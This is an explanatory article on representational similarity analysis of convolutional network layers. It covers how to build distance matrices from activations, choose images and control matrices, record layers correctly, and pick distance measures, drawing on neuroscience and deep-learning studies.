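# Representational similarity analysis of convolutional network layers: what distance matrices show about learned categories

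## What a matrix of activation distances is and what it is used for

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying how a system such as a brain region or an artificial neural network responds to a set of images. A researcher presents the images, measures how different the system's responses are for every pair, and enters the results in a square table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which has one row and one column per image. Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brains with each other and with computer models, and researchers now also apply it to the layers of image-recognition networks. They often compare a layer's RDM with one built from the images' labels, in which the distance is 0 for two photographs of cats and 1 for a cat and a truck. If the two matrices are similar, the layer places images of one category near each other and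 far from the rest. It is less clear whether this would show that the network has learned the category.

### Networks, layers and activation patterns

A convolutional neural network is a program typically used to sort images into categories. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the network classifies most of the labelled example images correctly. An image passes through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, small filters (grids of weights a few pixels wide) slide across the image, and each filter produces one number at each position. The number is high where the image patch matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer's filters slide over the resulting maps of numbers, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. Between convolutional layers,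 pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the maximum or average of each small neighbourhood. Finally, a classifier turns the remaining numbers into one score per category, and the highest-scoring category is the network's answer.

A unit is a position in a layer that outputs a number, and that number is the unit's activation for a given image. An image's activation pattern is the list of all activations in one layer for that image. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, a tutorial for beginners, Theiss (2024) runs 100 photographs through AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The layer just before AlexNet's final scores has 4,096 units, so its activations form a table with 100 rows, one per image, and 4,096 columns, one per unit.

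A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three marks a point in a room. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but distance works there as it does in a room. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brain responses this way, with each neuron supplying one coordinate and each object a person or animal sees becoming a point. They call the arrangement of the points the representational geometry. For a network layer, two images lie close together when the layer responds to them in nearly the same way.

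The RDM records this arrangement. For Theiss's 100 images, it is a 100 by 100 table. The diagonal cells are zero because they hold each image's distance from itself, and the values above the diagonal repeat those below it, which leaves 4,950 different distances. The first two images, both airplanes, are about 79 units apart in AlexNet's layer. That figure means very little without the other 4,949, since 79 may be close or far depending on how widely the layer spreads the other images.

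### Why distances and not units

Comparing two networks unit by unit is difficult because the numbering of units is arbitrary. If someone trains the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, there is no reason for unit 17 in one copy to have the same function as unit 17 in the other. The number of units often differs too. The corresponding layer of ResNet-50, another network in Theiss's tutorial, has 2,048 units, while AlexNet's has 4,096. The same problem arises when comparing two layers of a single network, or two brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that a neuron-to-neuron match between individuals cannot exist, because individuals have different numbers of neurons.

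Comparing distances removes the need to match units between systems. The usual straight-line distance between two activation patterns adds up one term per unit, so the order of the units does not matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists the changes that do not affect these distances: shuffling the units, rotating the whole cloud of points, or shifting all of it by the same amount. Two RDMs made from the same 100 images have the same 100 rows and columns in the same order, whatever their source, so a researcher can compare them cell by cell. One of them may come from a brain scan, or from labels alone. Theiss remarks that RSA avoids the problem of matching units without solving it, so an RDM carries no information about which unit does what.

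The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described the underlying idea in 1970. They argued that the internal state representing a square should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash, though it need not itself be square. They called this correspondence between relations among things and relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism. (In a first-order isomorphism, each representation would resemble its own object.) Their behavioural evidence came from people's judgements of how similar shapes are.

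By the late 1990s others had applied the idea to brain scans and artificial networks. Laakso and Cottrell, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), compared networks that had learned the same categorisation task from differently encoded inputs, and argued that distances are the correct basis for comparing neural representations. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the name and the general framework ten years later in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They were concerned that neuroscience had no common format for relating its three branches, which measured brain activity, measured behaviour and built computational models. They proposed the RDM as that format.

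In a study of monkeys and humans from the same year, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 images of isolated objects to compare activity in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual pathway. The monkey data were electrode recordings from 674 single neurons in two animals, and the human data were scanner readings from 316 small cubes of tissue in four people. Although the individual neurons and cubes of tissue had no one-to-one correspondence, the two distance matrices matched strikingly. In both species, distances tended to be large between animate and inanimate objects and smaller within either group, and faces lay especially close together. The matrices also matched within categories. The images appeared in random order and the distance calculation ignored the categories, so the analysis did not create the grouping.

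Researchers soon added deep networks to the comparison. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) tested 37 model representations against the same brain region, including the layers of a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Of the models they had not specially adjusted, that network came closest to the brain data and showed the clearest category divisions. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) applies the same procedure to brain-inspired networks newer than those of 2012 to 2014, and to human scans for 515 photographs. Many studies now omit brain data and examine only how a network's RDM relates to a set of categories.

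### What a sorted matrix looks like

Researchers usually draw an RDM as a grid of coloured cells, with dark cells for small distances and bright cells for large ones, for example. They can put the images in any order, but the order affects which patterns are easy to see. Suppose the 100 CIFAR-10 images are sorted by category, with ten airplanes first, then ten automobiles, and so on. If the layer groups images by category, ten dark squares appear along the diagonal on a bright background, each containing the distances among the ten images of one category. If the layer's distances are unrelated to the categories, the grid looks evenly speckled except for the line of zeros on the diagonal. Putting the images in random order hides the squares without changing any of the distances.

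Most real matrices fall in between. One category may form a dark square while the one next to it stays bright, which means that the layer's activations are similar across members of the first category but not the second. Squares can also nest, as when all the animals form a large, moderately dark block containing a darker one for faces.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives figures for a block pattern of this sort in a convolutional layer of a network for CIFAR-10. The figures are similarities rather than distances, so higher values mean that two categories are more alike. The average similarity is 0.86 among the four vehicle categories, 0.85 among the six animal categories, and 0.72 between a vehicle and an animal. Cat and dog are the most alike, at 0.97, and airplane and frog are the least alike, at 0.59. The blocks are clear, but each row of the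 table averages many images of one category. This removes the variation among individual images, so the table cannot show whether single pictures of cats are closer to each other than to pictures of dogs.

An image-by-image matrix tends to be messier. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, used 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". They took one layer from each of the five convolution-and-pooling stages of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and computed distances from the correlations between its filters' outputs instead of from the raw activations. When the rows were ordered by class, some of the 47 classes were visible in the matrices, most clearly in the last three layers. They also had an algorithm group the images by distance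 alone for each of twelve networks, and even the best grouping captured only about half of the information in the human labels. None of these networks had been trained on texture classes, so a matrix can show some block structure for categories the network was not trained on.

### Which network, and in what order

A network's training history therefore affects what its matrix can show. The task-trained network is the one under study, and it has been trained on the categories in question. An untrained network has the same architecture but still has its random starting weights. An off-the-shelf pretrained network has been trained on another collection, usually ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photographs, and then released for anyone to use. Fine-tuning a pretrained network means training it further on a new task. Theiss's tutorial uses an off-the-shelf AlexNet, which gives 1,000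 scores, one per ImageNet category. Theiss records its activations for CIFAR-10 images without changing any weights. Making the network classify those images would require replacing its last layer with one that gives ten scores and then fine-tuning that layer. If the network's matrix already has ten dark squares before that, training on CIFAR-10 cannot have produced them.

To run the full analysis, the researcher first chooses images and writes down the label RDM, along with any control RDM for a rival explanation such as similar colours or shapes. The researcher then runs the images through the network, records the activation patterns in a layer, and computes the distances between them to get the layer's RDM. Next, the researcher calculates the label match, a score for how well the layer's RDM agrees with the label RDM, and uses a statistical test to estimate how easily chance could have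 produced that score. Repeating these steps for every layer, and for the untrained and off-the-shelf networks, shows where the category structure arises and how much of it the training added.

### Geometry, readability and use

A high label match is evidence that images with the same label tend to be closer together in this layer than images with different labels. By itself, it does not establish that the category can be read out from the layer or that the network uses the category to decide. One of these three claims can be true while another is false.

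Readability concerns what a further mechanism could extract from a layer's activations. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. The classifier needs to be simple because a powerful enough decoder could find the category almost anywhere, so its success would be weak evidence about any particular layer. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that the retina already holds all the visual information that any later brain region has, and in the same way an image's pixels already hold all the information about the image that a network's layers have.

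Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw ten imaginary arrangements of points, most of them in two categories, and several show that how easily a category can be read out is only loosely related to the geometry. In one, the points form two tight, separate clumps, so the RDM has two dark squares and a probe succeeds easily. In another, the points form a single cloud with one category in each half. A straight cut still separates the categories perfectly, but many points near the cut have close neighbours on the other side, and the squares in the matrix are faint. In a third, the categories lie along parallel lines, with each point opposite a partner from the other category, so a point may be nearer to its partner than to the far end of its own line. Well-separated clumps make a category easy to read out, but a weak block pattern does not show that the category is unreadable.

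Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte measured how far category explains an RDM and found that every layer of their deep network fell short of the brain region. They then trained linear classifiers on the activations of one of the last layers to separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. A weighted combination of the classifiers' outputs and the network's layers matched the brain region's level of category structure on images not used in the fitting. Linear classifiers could therefore read these distinctions from the layer's activations, although the distinctions contributed too little to the distances between activations to match the brain region.

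RSA does not test whether a network uses the information in a layer, because use is a matter of cause and effect and RSA involves no intervention. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) hold that calling brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour, and that the way to test this is to manipulate the activity and observe the effect on behaviour. The same experiment is far easier in a network, where a researcher can change the activations in one layer, run the remaining layers and see whether the answer changes. Klabunde and colleagues warn that networks with seemingly similar representations can still give different outputs. A layer may well separate two kinds of image along a direction that the final classifier ignores.

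## Choosing the images and writing down what the labels predict

Choosing the images comes first because a badly chosen set can produce a clean block pattern in the distance matrix that is unrelated to category, and later statistical analysis can only partly correct for this.

### Which images to show

The images should not come from the network's training set. Late in training, the activation patterns of all the training images in a category can converge towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this effect in the last layer before the classifier. They divided the spread within categories by the spread between categories, so a value of zero means that all images of a category land on the same point. For a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, the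 ratio fell towards zero on the training images but not on the test images. They found the same gap in other networks and on four other image collections, although in some cases even the training images kept some spread.

An RDM made from training images can therefore exaggerate how strongly the network would group new images by category, and can even show categories that do not exist. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. Networks with enough units memorised the random labels, and their last-layer activations clustered accordingly. Sorting those training images by their random labels would give ten dark squares, though the images in each square have nothing in common except the label. New images could not show the same squares, because random labels contain no rule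 that the network could apply to them. For an off-the-shelf network, the images to avoid are those in its training set.

Each category should have the same number of images. Ten categories of ten images give 450 same-category pairs, 45 from each category. If the 100 images were instead 55 dogs and five images from each of nine other categories, 1,485 of the 1,575 same-category pairs would be pairs of dogs. A layer that grouped only the dogs would then look almost as if it grouped all ten categories.

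The number of distances grows quickly with the number of images, because *n* images give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The 96 images that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used, half animate and half inanimate, give 4,560. The share of pairs in the same category falls from nearly half with two equal categories to less than a tenth with ten, so scores from image sets with different numbers of categories are hard to compare.

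The researcher can give each image its own row in the RDM, or first average the activation patterns of all the images in a category. Averages are less noisy, but four category averages leave only six distances, all between different categories. The simplest label RDM would have a 1 for all six, so it could not be correlated with the distances from the network. Averages can still show whether dogs are closer to cats than to trucks.

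Finally, a result holds only for the kind of images sampled. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision networks on 23 image collections. They measured how similar each pair of networks was on one collection, then checked whether the same pairs were the most similar on another. The average correlation between two collections was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The ranking of pairs mostly carried over, but the similarity values varied. Aircraft photographs and medical images agreed poorly with almost every other collection, and networks trained on labelled categories were the least consistent. These comparisons were between networks, so the figures do not apply directly to label matches, but they are a good reason not to extend a result from animal photographs to medical scans.

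### From labels to a matrix

The simplest label RDM is the same/different matrix, which has a 0 for each pair of images that share a label and a 1 for every other pair. With 16 photographs, four each of dogs, cats, cars and trucks, 24 of the 120 pairs get a 0 and 96 get a 1. Each cell below represents a 4 by 4 block of the full matrix.

| Same/different | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
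| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This matrix treats a dog and a cat as no more alike than a dog and a truck. Many layers do not behave this way, including the CIFAR-10 layer described earlier, where cat and dog were the most similar categories. A hierarchical matrix gives an intermediate value to the 32 pairs that combine two kinds of animal or two kinds of vehicle:

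| Hierarchical | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The 0.5 comes from averaging two same/different matrices, one for the four categories and one for animal versus vehicle. If the researcher later compares only the rank order of the distances, any value between 0 and 1 gives the same result. The researcher can also keep the levels separate. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* uses 114 category matrices, each with a 1 wherever only one image of a pair belongs to that category. The categories range from narrow ones such as "great dane" to broad ones such as "organism/living".

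For a continuous property such as size or brightness, each entry in a graded matrix is the difference between two images' values. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* uses differences in rank, so a pattern with contrast 0.9 is at distance 1 from a pattern with contrast 0.7, distance 2 from one with 0.5 and distance 3 from one with 0.3. Orientation needs a small correction because it is circular. A line at 22.5 degrees is as close to one at 157.5 degrees as to one at 67.5.

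The question is often whether a layer represents categories or only a smooth scale that someone has divided in two. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* compares three matrices for 30 orientations. In the first, distance grows with the angle between two orientations. In the second, all orientations are equally far apart, and in the third, distance depends only on category. The experiments also used two rules for dividing the orientations into categories, so the same two orientations could share a category under one rule but not the other. A researcher could similarly separate the effect of category from that of visual similarity in networks by training two copies of a network on the same images with different labels.

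### Categories or a continuous scale: the digit-boundary study

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, gives a recent template for such a contest, with numbers in place of images. Categorical perception is a well-known effect in psychology: two items on opposite sides of a category boundary seem more different than two equally spaced items on the same side. Cacioli looked for a similar effect between one-digit and two-digit numbers in six language models. The models read the numbers from 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences, and Cacioli averaged each number's activations over four sentences. This averages over contexts and still leaves one row per number. Each layer's distances then faced five candidate matrices:

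| Matrix | Distance between two numbers | 8 and 9 | 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Their difference | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous | Difference between their logarithms | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Categorical | 0 if they have equally many digits, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | Continuous distance, plus 1 across the boundary | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Multiplicative | Continuous distance, multiplied across the boundary (here by 2) | 0.12 | 0.21 |

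Before collecting data, Cacioli publicly registered the main comparison, which was between the continuous and additive matrices. The additive matrix had the higher correlation at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. Its average advantage was modest, between 0.02 and 0.09, but at the boundary between 99 and 100 it was between 0.16 and 0.48.

A mixed matrix can have an unfair advantage if the researcher tunes the size of the boost until it fits. Cacioli fixed the boost at 1. For the numbers from 4 to 20, the exact value hardly mattered because the scoring used only rank order. Any boost above about 0.71 gives the same score, since it ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that does not.

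The controls are more persuasive than the main result. When Cacioli placed a false boundary at 15, the continuous matrix fit better in all six models. A false boundary at 150 gave the additive matrix an advantage of at most 0.04. Contrary to the registered prediction, the continuous matrix also fit better for temperatures, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. Made-up words such as "blicket" showed almost no boundary effect when the prompt didn't state their order, and only a weak one when it did.

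Cacioli concludes that the effect comes from the format of the numbers, because 10 has one more character than 9. The models did not need a concept of "two-digit number", and only two of the six placed the boundary at or near 10 when asked. In one model, Cacioli pushed the activations along the direction that separates the two groups. This changed the model's confidence in comparing numbers by 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16. Yet the boundary pattern was strongest in the middle and later layers, so a good fit did not show where the distinction affected the output.

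### Control matrices

Each rival explanation needs its own control RDM. For pixels, the researcher subtracts one image from the other, position by position. For colour, the distance can be the difference between the images' average colours. For background, it can be 0 if two photographs have the same kind of scene and 1 if they don't. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, suggest that a network may rely too much on the savannah if lions always appear there.

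Shape is harder to capture in a single matrix. In *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024) made one control matrix from the overlap between silhouettes and another from aspect ratio, calculated from each object's perimeter and area. They compared both with recordings from four electrode grids in human visual cortex. All four matched the silhouette matrix, but only three matched the aspect-ratio matrix. If aspect ratio had been the only control, shape would have seemed irrelevant to the fourth grid's recordings.

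A pixel control does not rule out shape either. Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented figures that combined three outlines (tall, square and wide) with three styles (spiky, smooth and cube-like). Pixel differences follow the outline, but people group the figures by style. The upper layers of three convolutional networks also followed the style, and their match with the pixel matrix dropped sharply. A researcher who controlled only for pixels could therefore mistake a match to perceived shape for a match to category.

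The researcher should choose the controls before seeing the result. Colour and shape can each be measured in many ways, and some measures will match a given layer better than others by luck. Someone hoping for a category effect could keep only the controls that match the layer less well than the label RDM does, and a sceptic could keep adding controls until one matches it better. Registering the list in advance, as Cacioli did, prevents both.

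### Checking the overlap before running the network

The researcher can compare the label RDM with each control RDM before running the network, since both depend only on the images. Suppose that in the 16-photograph example all the animals are on grass and all the vehicles are on roads. Over the 120 pairs, the background matrix correlates with the same/different matrix at 0.53 and with the hierarchical matrix at 0.90. Its correlation with a plain animal/vehicle matrix is 1, so no analysis of these photographs could distinguish a layer that separates animals from vehicles from one that separates grass from roads.

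The best remedy is to change the photographs. If two of the four images in each category are on grass and two are on a road, the correlations fall to −0.13 and −0.11. They are slightly negative because an image is never paired with itself, which removes the pairs that would match on everything. This effect shrinks in larger sets. The 256 patterns in *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* vary in contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation, and the matrices for these features correlate at about −0.008.

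When new images are not available, the researcher can drop the existing images that cause most of the overlap, or use a partial correlation, which discounts the part of a match that the control explains. Partial correlation requires the label and control matrices to differ on some pairs of images, and it is unreliable when they differ on only a few. If they differ on none, the researcher can claim only that the layer separates animals on grass from vehicles on roads.

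### Separating shape from category

In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used two sets of greyscale images on plain backgrounds to test whether networks that seem to group objects by category are really grouping them by shape.

Set A has 32 images, half of them of animals. Half of the 32 images show elongated objects, such as a slug and a wooden spoon, and the rest show compact ones, such as a guinea pig and a squash. Set B has 54 images in six categories: animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools. Each category has one object in each of nine shape types. For example, an owl and a bunch of grapes have the same shape type.

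To check that shape and category were separated, Zeman and colleagues summarised each image by the orientation and scale of its edges in coarse regions, then trained a simple classifier on these summaries. For Set A, for example, they trained it to distinguish elongated animals from other elongated objects, then tested it on compact ones. The classifier identified shape correctly in 87.5% of cases for Set A and 69% for Set B. It identified category correctly in 37.5% and 10% of cases, below the chance levels of 50% and 17%, so it could not identify category from these simple image features.

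The matrices came from people's judgements instead of 0/1 labels. Four participants for Set A and 16 for Set B arranged the images so that similar ones lay close together, once by meaning and once by shape. The shape and category matrices were almost uncorrelated for Set B (0.006), but they correlated at 0.48 for Set A, so Zeman and colleagues used partial correlations there. Matrices made from 0/1 labels would have correlated at about −0.03, assuming eight images in each combination of category and shape. People's judgements of shape and category can therefore be correlated even when the design is balanced.

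The networks were CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all off-the-shelf and pretrained on ImageNet. In the first layer, most shape matches were already above the threshold for statistical significance, between 0.12 and 0.24 for Set A and between 0.24 and 0.36 for Set B. Category matches stayed around or below the threshold through most of each network, then rose in the last few layers and peaked in the final one. The final-layer correlations were:

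| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of shape. The late rise in the category score supports this, but shape still had the higher score in the final layer in four of the eight comparisons. They also suggest that having fewer categories raises the category score, but only CaffeNet and GoogLeNet scored higher on Set A's two categories than on Set B's six. Brain scans of people viewing the same images showed a similar progression, with shape strongest in early visual cortex and category emerging further along the visual pathway.

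In an earlier experiment, Kubilius and colleagues showed Set B to three of these networks and found comparable category matches when they reduced the objects to silhouettes. An owl and a bunch of grapes have similar overall shapes, but their outlines differ in detail, and those details may be enough to indicate the category. The later study therefore separates category from overall shape as people judge it, but not from every feature of the outline.

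Fruits tend to be smooth and round, while cars have more corners, so the shape and category matrices are often similar for everyday photographs. With such images, the first layer's match with shape would also have counted as a match with category. The category score would probably have been above the threshold from the first layer onwards, so every layer would have seemed to group objects by category.

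## From layer activations to a distance matrix

The label RDM depends only on the images, but the layer's RDM also depends on how the researcher runs the network, which values they record and how they measure distance. A mistake in running the network or recording the values can give activations that the network would never produce in normal use. Several distance measures are defensible, and the choice between them can change which images count as alike.

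### Running the network

The researcher first switches the network to evaluation mode, because dropout and batch normalisation work differently during training. In training mode, dropout sets a random selection of units to zero, so the same photograph gives a different activation pattern on every run. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's outputs using their average and spread over the batch (the images processed together), so an image's activations depend on the other images in its batch. If ten dogs formed one batch and ten trucks the next, batch normalisation would subtract the dogs' average from the dogs and the trucks' average from the trucks, removing much of the difference between the categories. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use fixed averages stored during training.

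Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' matrices for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For networks trained with 60% dropout, two copies' matrices shared 64.7% of their variance on average. When the researchers kept dropout on during the test and averaged ten matrices per copy, the figure rose slightly, to 67.8%.

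The images also need the preprocessing that the network expects, such as resizing and scaling of pixel values. According to *Models and pre-trained weights*, a documentation page for the neural-network library PyTorch, there is no standard recipe, and the right one can differ even between two sets of weights for the same architecture. The library has two sets for ResNet-50, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%, so a researcher should report which set they used. Each set comes with its own preprocessing function. Theiss's tutorial, *Representational similarity analysis*, applies each network's own function to the same 100 photographs. A task-trained network should receive images preprocessed like its test images, without the random crops and flips that are common in training. Wrongly scaled images often produce no error message, so it helps to check that the network still classifies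 at its usual accuracy.

Image size can also be a problem, because CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and AlexNet takes images 224 pixels wide. Theiss enlarged the pictures, which made them blurry. Mehrer and colleagues instead collected larger photographs from the same ten categories for their tests of AlexNet.

### Recording a layer

Most units compute a weighted sum and then pass it through a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two images give a pair of units the values (−3, 2) and (−1, 2), the distance between the patterns is 2 before the ReLU and 0 after it, because both become (0, 2). In a simple network, the next layer receives only the values after the ReLU, so those are the ones to record when studying what later layers can use. Some researchers record the values before the ReLU instead, as Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) did in *The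 illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* for the ResNet18 layers they compared with recordings from monkey brains.

A layer's name may not make clear which values the software will return. PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* explains that requesting "layer4" of ResNet-50 returns the output of the block's last operation, a ReLU. In other models the last operation may not be the one the researcher wants, so the documentation recommends checking the model's code.

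The software can also overwrite a recording. In *Inconsistencies in getting intermediate layer outputs*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, a user recorded what was meant to be the same ResNet-50 layer in two ways and got very different numbers. One recording came from the wrong layer. It also stored only a reference to the output's memory, which the network then overwrote with the results of the next addition and ReLU. After the user recorded the right layer and copied its values immediately, the two methods agreed exactly. If a recording from before a ReLU contains no negative numbers, overwriting is a likely cause.

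### Flattening or averaging the feature maps

Flattening turns a convolutional layer's maps into one long list, with an entry for every filter at every position. Averaging keeps only the mean of each map. For example, if a filter with a 2 by 2 map responds to a dog's ear, the flattened map could be (1, 0, 0, 0) when the ear is in the top left corner and (0, 0, 0, 1) when it is in the bottom right. These patterns are √2 apart. Both maps average 0.25, so the distance after averaging is 0.

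Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*, measured the effect in a ResNet18. They cut two overlapping squares from each photograph, one from the upper left and one from the lower left. The squares shared about 69% of their pixels, but their flattened maps had low similarity through nearly the whole network. The last layer was the only one where squares from the same photograph were slightly more alike than squares from different ones.

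Flattening can hide a category whose members appear in different places. It can also create a false category. If every dog is on the left of the image and every truck is on the right, position alone may separate them.

Wald and colleagues propose a third option. For each pair of images, an algorithm matches the positions in one map to those in the other to make the maps as similar as possible. In the example with the ear, the distance would again be 0. Unlike averaging, matching also preserves which features occur together. Suppose two filters respond at the same position in one image and at different positions in another. Their averages are the same in both images, but no rearrangement of positions makes the two sets of maps equal. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the algorithm must find a new match for every pair of images, and the work per pair grows with the cube of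 the number of positions.

It is reasonable to average a layer's maps before computing distances if the network itself averages them next. The last convolutional block of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 for each image, or 100,352 numbers. The network then averages each map, so the 2,048 numbers per image in Theiss's tutorial are what the classifier receives. Earlier layers pass on their full maps, and averaging these would discard information about position that the network still uses. For these layers, computing distances with and without averaging shows how much the result depends on position.

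### Four distances

The next step is to compute the distance between every two activation patterns. In the formulas below, *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are the activations of unit *k* for the two images, x̄ and ȳ are the mean activations of the two patterns, and Σ sums over all units. The last two columns give the distance from (1, 2, 3) to a pattern ten times as strong and to a pattern with 10 added to every unit.

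| Distance | Formula | To (10, 20, 30) | To (11, 12, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √Σ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² | 33.7 | 17.3 |
| Squared Euclidean | Σ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² | 1,134 | 300 |
| Cosine | 1 − Σ*x*ₖ*y*ₖ / (√Σ*x*ₖ² · √Σ*y*ₖ²) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 1 − Σ(*x*ₖ − x̄)(*y*ₖ − ȳ) / (√Σ(*x*ₖ − x̄)² · √Σ(*y*ₖ − ȳ)²) | 0 | 0 |

Euclidean distance does not distinguish a difference in overall activation strength from a difference in which units respond. Squaring the distances preserves their order but increases the large ones relative to the small ones. This can affect the comparison with the labels if it uses the distances' values and not just their ranks.

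Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two patterns, measured from the origin, where every activation is zero. It ignores overall strength, so multiplying a pattern by ten doesn't change the distance. Correlation distance first subtracts each pattern's average, so it also ignores a constant added to every unit. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) used a rank version of correlation distance for 118 images and eight network layers. This version replaces the activations in each pattern with their ranks before computing the correlation, so only the order of the units' responses matters.

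Another measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how responses vary and co-vary (*A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity*, 2026). It gives less weight to differences along directions in which responses are noisy. It is common in brain research, where repeated measurements of the response to one image differ.

Studies differ in which distance measure they use. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, use correlation distance to compare networks with brains and human judgements. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), which compares networks for analysing tissue images, uses Euclidean distance because it is more robust to noise. That reason matters less for single images in evaluation mode, where there is no measurement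 noise. The choice should depend more on whether differences in activation strength are relevant. For instance, a high-contrast photograph may activate a layer more strongly than a faint photograph of the same object, and a researcher may not want that difference to affect the distance.

The choice of distance measure can affect the conclusion. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić describes a 2014 study by Ramírez and colleagues of a brain region that responds to faces. They showed people faces turned to five angles and tested two explanations of the region's responses: that each neuron responds most strongly to a single view, or that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45° left and 45° right. The single-view explanation fit better when they used correlation distance, but they could not distinguish the two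 explanations when they used Euclidean distance.

Mehrer and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure has a large effect in networks too. In the final layer of ten copies trained without dropout, the matrices of two copies shared 44% of their variance under correlation distance and 74% under Euclidean distance. They suggest that differences in overall activation strength partly explain the higher figure, because these can overshadow finer differences between patterns. The higher agreement therefore doesn't prove that Euclidean distance is the better choice.

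### Weak patterns and rotated axes

Because cosine and correlation distance ignore the overall strength of a pattern, they can make two barely active patterns look far apart. The patterns (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) have a Euclidean distance of only 0.14, but their correlation distance is 1.5 out of a maximum of 2. The patterns (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) have the same correlation distance, but their Euclidean distance is 14.1. An image that hardly activates a layer may therefore appear very different from every other image because of a few tiny activations. Researchers using either measure should also compute the length of each pattern, √Σ*x*ₖ², and check whether the weakest patterns account for the largest distances.

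Correlation distance also depends on the axes used to describe the patterns. The patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine distance of 1 and a correlation distance of 1.5. A quarter turn in the plane of the first two axes moves them to (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The angle and the Euclidean distance between them stay the same, so the cosine distance is still 1, but the correlation distance falls to 0.5. This happens because correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the axes, and the turn changes the second pattern's average from 1/3 to −1/3. Renumbering the units does not change any of the four measures.

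Rotation matters in practice because of an optional step that reduces the number of dimensions. Flattened layers can have hundreds of thousands of entries per image, which slows the computation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the images' patterns vary most and keeps only the first few as new axes. Anthes and colleagues reduced each layer of their ResNet18 to 1,000 dimensions and chose cosine distance because rotation doesn't change it.

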